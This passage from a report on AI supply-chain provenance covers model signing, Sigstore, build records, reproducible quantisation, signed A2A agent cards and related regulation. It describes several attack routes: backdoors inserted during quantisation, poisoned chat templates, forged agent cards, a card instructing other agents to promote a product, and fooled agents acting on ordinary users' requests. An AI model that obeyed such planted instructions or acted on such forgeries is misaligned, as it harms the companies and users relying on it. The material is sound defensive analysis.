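None of these figures measure fatigue, because the researchers assumed that people would always approve honest actions and stop malicious ones. An experiment with real clerks would have to mix a few fraudulent payments into weeks of ordinary ones and count how many the clerks caught. The wording of the question would matter too. The clerk may read that the account has been verified if the fooled assistant writes the question, but will read that the number came from an e-mailed scan and differs from the one on file if the interpreter writes it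 from its own records.

Each vendor currently defines and enforces such rules in its own way. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced that its project on generative AI had taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to extend the project's guidance to controls that operate while an agent is running. A shared standard could help a company that buys its assistant, payments agent and tools from different suppliers, though the company would still have to decide which accounts its agents may pay.

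## How can the origin of a model, a tool or a message be checked, and what does that prove?

Payment limits and approval rules work only if the company is running the software it meant to install. To check this, it needs provenance, which is a hard-to-fake record of where a file or message came from and who has changed it.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Everyone who runs it on the same file gets the same hash. Changing one byte of a model file changes about half of the hash's bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so a match is good evidence that two files are identical.

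A hash on a model's download page helps little against an intruder, who can replace the hash along with the file. A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret, gives everyone the public key, and computes

signature = Sign(private key, hash(file))

The customer downloads the file, computes its hash and runs

Verify(public key, hash(file), signature) → valid or invalid

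An intruder without the publisher's private key can't make a valid signature for an altered file. But the customer must know that the public key belongs to the publisher. If the key came from the same hacked page as the model, the intruder could have replaced both.

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, links signatures to login accounts. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a company e-mail address, and receives a certificate linking the account to a new key that works for only a few minutes. The signature then goes into a public log. *Sentry* (2025) explains that the log, combined with a record of how the publisher signed the file, lets any user verify it. A publisher can also search the log for signatures that someone else made in its name.

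### Signing a whole model

A downloaded model usually consists of several files. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format released in June 2025 by an industry foundation for open-source security, signs a list of their hashes, so one signature covers them all. The list can include weights, configuration files and datasets, according to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). It can also include the chat template and any Python code.

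Hashing a very large model takes time. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that some models exceed a terabyte, and that every conversion or round of fine-tuning requires new hashes and a new signature. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, suggests hashing the files in parallel and splitting the largest ones.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Comparable figures for other hubs are hard to find. Programmers have been able to sign their code for much longer, and *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.87 billion commits, which are saved changes to source code. Only 0.02% of those signatures were of the type that includes Sigstore's.

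Even 17.6% may overstate how often people choose to sign. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on 33.3% of about 869,000 commits, but on only 9.65% after excluding bots and changes made through GitHub's website, which GitHub signs automatically. About 87% of the correctly signed commits came from bots or the website.

### The model in the invoice assistant

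Suppose the company in the invoice example downloads a model from a developer called Northfield, and the model's OMS signature is valid for Northfield's account. The table shows what the company has learned from the signature.

| Question | What the valid signature shows |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the files since Northfield signed them? | No, as far as the list covers them |
| Who published the model? | Someone who controlled Northfield's account or key |
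| Is Northfield honest? | Nothing |
| Was the training data clean? | Nothing, because any poison was already in the weights |
| Will the model behave safely? | Nothing |

The first two answers would have helped customers after the July break-in at Hugging Face, especially first-time customers with no earlier fingerprint to compare. A thief with a stolen access token can upload a file to Northfield's page but can't sign it as Northfield. However, an intruder can delete the signature, so CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model holds only for customers who refuse unsigned models.

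The customer also has to know which signer to expect. The owner of the Mir2k account hid a trojan in the account's models. The owner could have signed those models at upload and again after rewriting their templates, and every signature would have been valid for Mir2k. When a customer checks a Sigstore signature with the OMS program, they enter the name of the expected signer. If they copy that name from the attacker's page, the attacker's model will pass the check.

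Besides a list of files, a publisher can sign claims about how a model was made and about its properties, such as its score on a safety test, as CoSAI describes. Signing a claim doesn't make it true, but the publisher can't later deny making it, and customers who catch a false claim can stop trusting that publisher.

### Why nobody rebuilds the model

Signing also fails if an attacker alters the software before the publisher signs it. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders altered the company's software during its build, and the company signed and shipped it as usual. Build records address this gap by having the build system sign a statement that names the source code and the builder it used. SLSA, a set of standards for these records, grades them by how hard they are to forge. At the lowest level a record only has to exist, while at higher levels a separate build service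 has to produce it and protect it from tampering by the developers.

With ordinary software, outsiders can go further and repeat the build. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites tests in which more than 96% of packages in Debian, a version of Linux, were identical to the last byte when built twice under different conditions. An outsider can therefore compare a rebuilt package with the published one.

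Repeating the training of a large model is far more expensive. A common estimate of the arithmetic it takes is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Retraining a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10²³ operations. At 400 trillion operations a second per GPU, that is 500,000 GPU-hours, or three weeks on 1,000 GPUs. The verifier would also need the training data, which most developers don't release. Even then, the result would probably not match the original. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thousands of GPUs working together don't always add in the same order, and the differences grow as training continues. A model retrained without tampering could therefore look as different from the original as a tampered one.

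Rebuilding is more realistic for the last step, quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that a model fits on a smaller computer. Someone other than the developer often quantises the model, and the developer's signature doesn't cover the new file. That person could add a backdoor and sign the result with their own key.

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no model weights, and none of the other 198 recorded enough information for an outsider to rebuild the file under the researchers' rules, partly because the format has no place to record the build environment. The original weights and any calibration data could still be obtained for about three quarters of the repositories.

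They then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. With only the information on the models' pages, they reproduced one. After they supplied a compiler setting and the precision used for each group of weights, they reproduced seven exactly on one common type of processor. The compiler setting controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it calculates a × b + c, which is enough to change some stored weights. In a separate test, fixing this setting made the files identical on both types of processor, with no measurable loss of quality.

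The match must be exact because a looser comparison can miss tampering. When honest rebuilds differed slightly, randomly placed tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as normal variation, and the test missed a targeted edit. Even an exact match proves only that the compressed file came from the stated original. If Northfield's original weights contain a backdoor, the rebuild will reproduce it.

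### Training records and lists of ingredients

Signed training records could provide some of the missing evidence without retraining. During training, the software would record hashes of the datasets, the code, the starting weights and the finished model. Some processors can also sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs, so the customer has to trust the hardware maker rather than Northfield's account. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication.

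The invoice company could use such a record to rule out a model trained on a dataset it doesn't accept. If researchers later found poison in a dataset, the company could also check whether its own model had been trained on it. The record would not reveal undiscovered poison, because the hash of a dataset with 250 malicious documents in it looks like any other hash.

Sharif proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each answer a model gives. The proposal is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and has not been adopted as a standard. Liu and Tsai report that the draft allows some difference between the original and compressed weights, and a targeted edit might pass such a check.

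An AI bill of materials is a simpler document that lists a system's components, including its models, datasets and software packages. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, grew out of similar lists for ordinary software. If the invoice company had kept such a list, it could have found every machine with the vulnerable version of llama.cpp as soon as the GGUF flaw became public. According to Sharif, both formats record a model's history without verifying it cryptographically. A company can sign the list, but the signature doesn't prove that the entries are true.

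Many entries would also be blank. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face. Only 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named any training data. (Some of the rest may be original models with no base to name.)

### Tools and agents

A company can hash a skill or a locally installed tool when it approves it, and have its software refuse any other version until someone has reviewed the change. This doesn't work for a tool that runs on its supplier's server, because the company never receives the program. The company can still record the tool's description and watch for changes, but a currency converter could start copying payment details without any change to its description.

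Many tool servers also don't properly check who is calling them. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found authentication problems on 380 of the 414 internet-facing MCP servers it audited. It also found that 193 of the 464 servers confirmed in one scan were missing from the next scan three days later.

In the A2A protocol, an attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address where work is sent. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, sets out how to sign a card. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), software first puts the card in a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, so that equivalent copies have the same hash. The publisher then signs that form. The client agent's software repeats the conversion, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

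In Ghumare's example, the card itself gives the web address of the key. An attacker could therefore copy a card, sign it with a new key and change the address to point to that key. Any client that accepts whatever key the card names would accept the copy. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) describes signed cards as providing "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare more carefully writes that signing protects a card's integrity, but the client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

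Signing is optional, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls the assurance it provides "a baseline rather than a guarantee". A card can be manipulative even if its real publisher signed it. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people read them all and labelled 27 suspicious and one malicious. In the malicious card, the publisher told other agents that the advertised agent "should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency tools. The publisher presumably intended that wording and could have signed the card.

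The researchers propose having a separate model read each card before an agent uses it. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 bad cards and 14 of the 282 harmless ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false. The nine models they tested caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of a set of artificial attacks. An attacker who could keep revising a card against the same model would probably evade detection more often.

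Messages between agents have the same limitation as cards, since a fooled agent can put a valid signature on a false compliance note.

### Does anyone check?

A signature has no effect unless someone verifies it, and AI agents now do much of the installing. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) asked coding assistants to install six research programs. Shan made nine versions of each program, some with valid signatures, build records or component lists, some signed by the wrong party, and one with none of these. Shan ran 1,920 trials across three models, with and without an approval step before each command.

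The assistants opened one of these records before installation in only nine trials, and they never ran a command to verify one, so wrong signatures made no difference. In a smaller set of trials with more advanced models, the most capable model, which cost about a dollar per trial, also verified nothing.

The assistants were installing from a copy of the project they had already received, which may have looked safer than a download. An instruction to check signatures might also have changed the result. But Shan sensibly concludes that the program that runs the assistant should do the checking itself and block the installation if the check fails. The check would then run every time, regardless of what a README file says.

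### What hubs can do

A model hub can run such checks on every file that passes through it. CoSAI suggests that hubs verify signatures on upload and reject models with incomplete signatures or with files that aren't on the signed list. Hubs can also encourage users to choose safetensors, scan pickle files, and show users any custom code before they agree to run it. Scanning weights for backdoors is harder, because the available scanners miss some kinds of backdoor and can raise false alarms.

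Checking GGUF files for hidden templates and programs should require reading fairly little data. Liu and Tsai downloaded only 8 to 16 MB of each GGUF file to read its header. At 16 MB each, checking the 1.8 million GGUF files that Hugging Face hosted in April would mean reading less than 30 terabytes. The header contains the chat template and, as Düzgün explains, shows where the weights should end. A hub can therefore compare that point with the file's size and look more closely at any file that is too long.

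A hub has to repeat these checks whenever a file changes. Mir2k, for example, rewrote its templates days after uploading its models. A hub could hold back any update that changes a template or adds code until a scanner or a person has reviewed it, and show customers exactly what changed. That would mean accepting some responsibility for templates, but Hugging Face has told researchers that poisoned templates are not a vulnerability in its system. A hub should also rescan old files when its scanners improve. Customers can protect themselves by downloading a specific version, identified by its hash, instead of the latest one, but they then have to watch for security fixes, which they won't receive automatically.

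### What governments ask for

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published voluntary joint guidance on AI data security. It advises organisations to use reliable sources, track where their data came from, check hashes and sign trusted versions of datasets. Checking hashes would stop the attack in which someone buys an expired web address from a dataset's list and changes the file there, provided the list recorded each file's original hash. It would not catch data that was already poisoned when the dataset's creators first saved it.

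NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to adapt existing login and access standards to agents. The project would give agents their own identities, link each one to the person it acts for, and record which data influenced its actions. Linking agents to people might have exposed the ServiceNow attack, in which an administrator's agents carried out an ordinary user's request. The draft leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, which would most worry a company that meets strangers' agents through A2A. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft received more than 600 formal responses.

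The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to keep a machine-readable list of their software components. Makers have had to report vulnerabilities and incidents since September 2026, and most of the Act's other requirements apply from December 2027.

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act addresses the attacks in this report more directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour, including, where appropriate, through measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It does not prescribe signatures or a bill of materials. The requirement was due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The listed uses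 include recruitment, so the model that reads CVs would have to comply. The company in the example would probably have no duty under this article to check its model, because paying invoices is not a listed use.

### The cost to small publishers

A small publisher can easily sign a model with the free OMS software. Signing takes one command, and with Sigstore there is no long-term key to protect. But Sigstore also records the publisher's account name in a public log, which may put off people who publish under a pseudonym.

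Documenting a model's history is much harder. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model can describe their own data but can't list the base model's training data if its developer never disclosed it. If companies accepted only models with complete records, they would exclude many honest volunteers as well as criminals, and large developers could still decide how much to reveal. The Cyber Resilience Act avoids part of this problem by exempting open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

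Hubs could take over some of the work. A volunteer could submit the original weights and settings, and the hub could compress the model, sign the file and publish a build record that others can check. GitHub's automatic signatures suggest that many more people would take part this way than if they had to do it themselves. This arrangement would also make the hub's build system a more attractive target, so outsiders would still need to rebuild some files to check them.

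In the meantime, a few publishers could make many compressed models easier to rebuild. The 198 popular repositories in Liu and Tsai's study belonged to 61 publishers, and 18 of the 19 model pages that named the software version used for compression came from two publishers who included it in their standard text. If those two added the compiler setting and the precision of each group of weights to that text, anyone rebuilding one of their newer files would have much less to guess.
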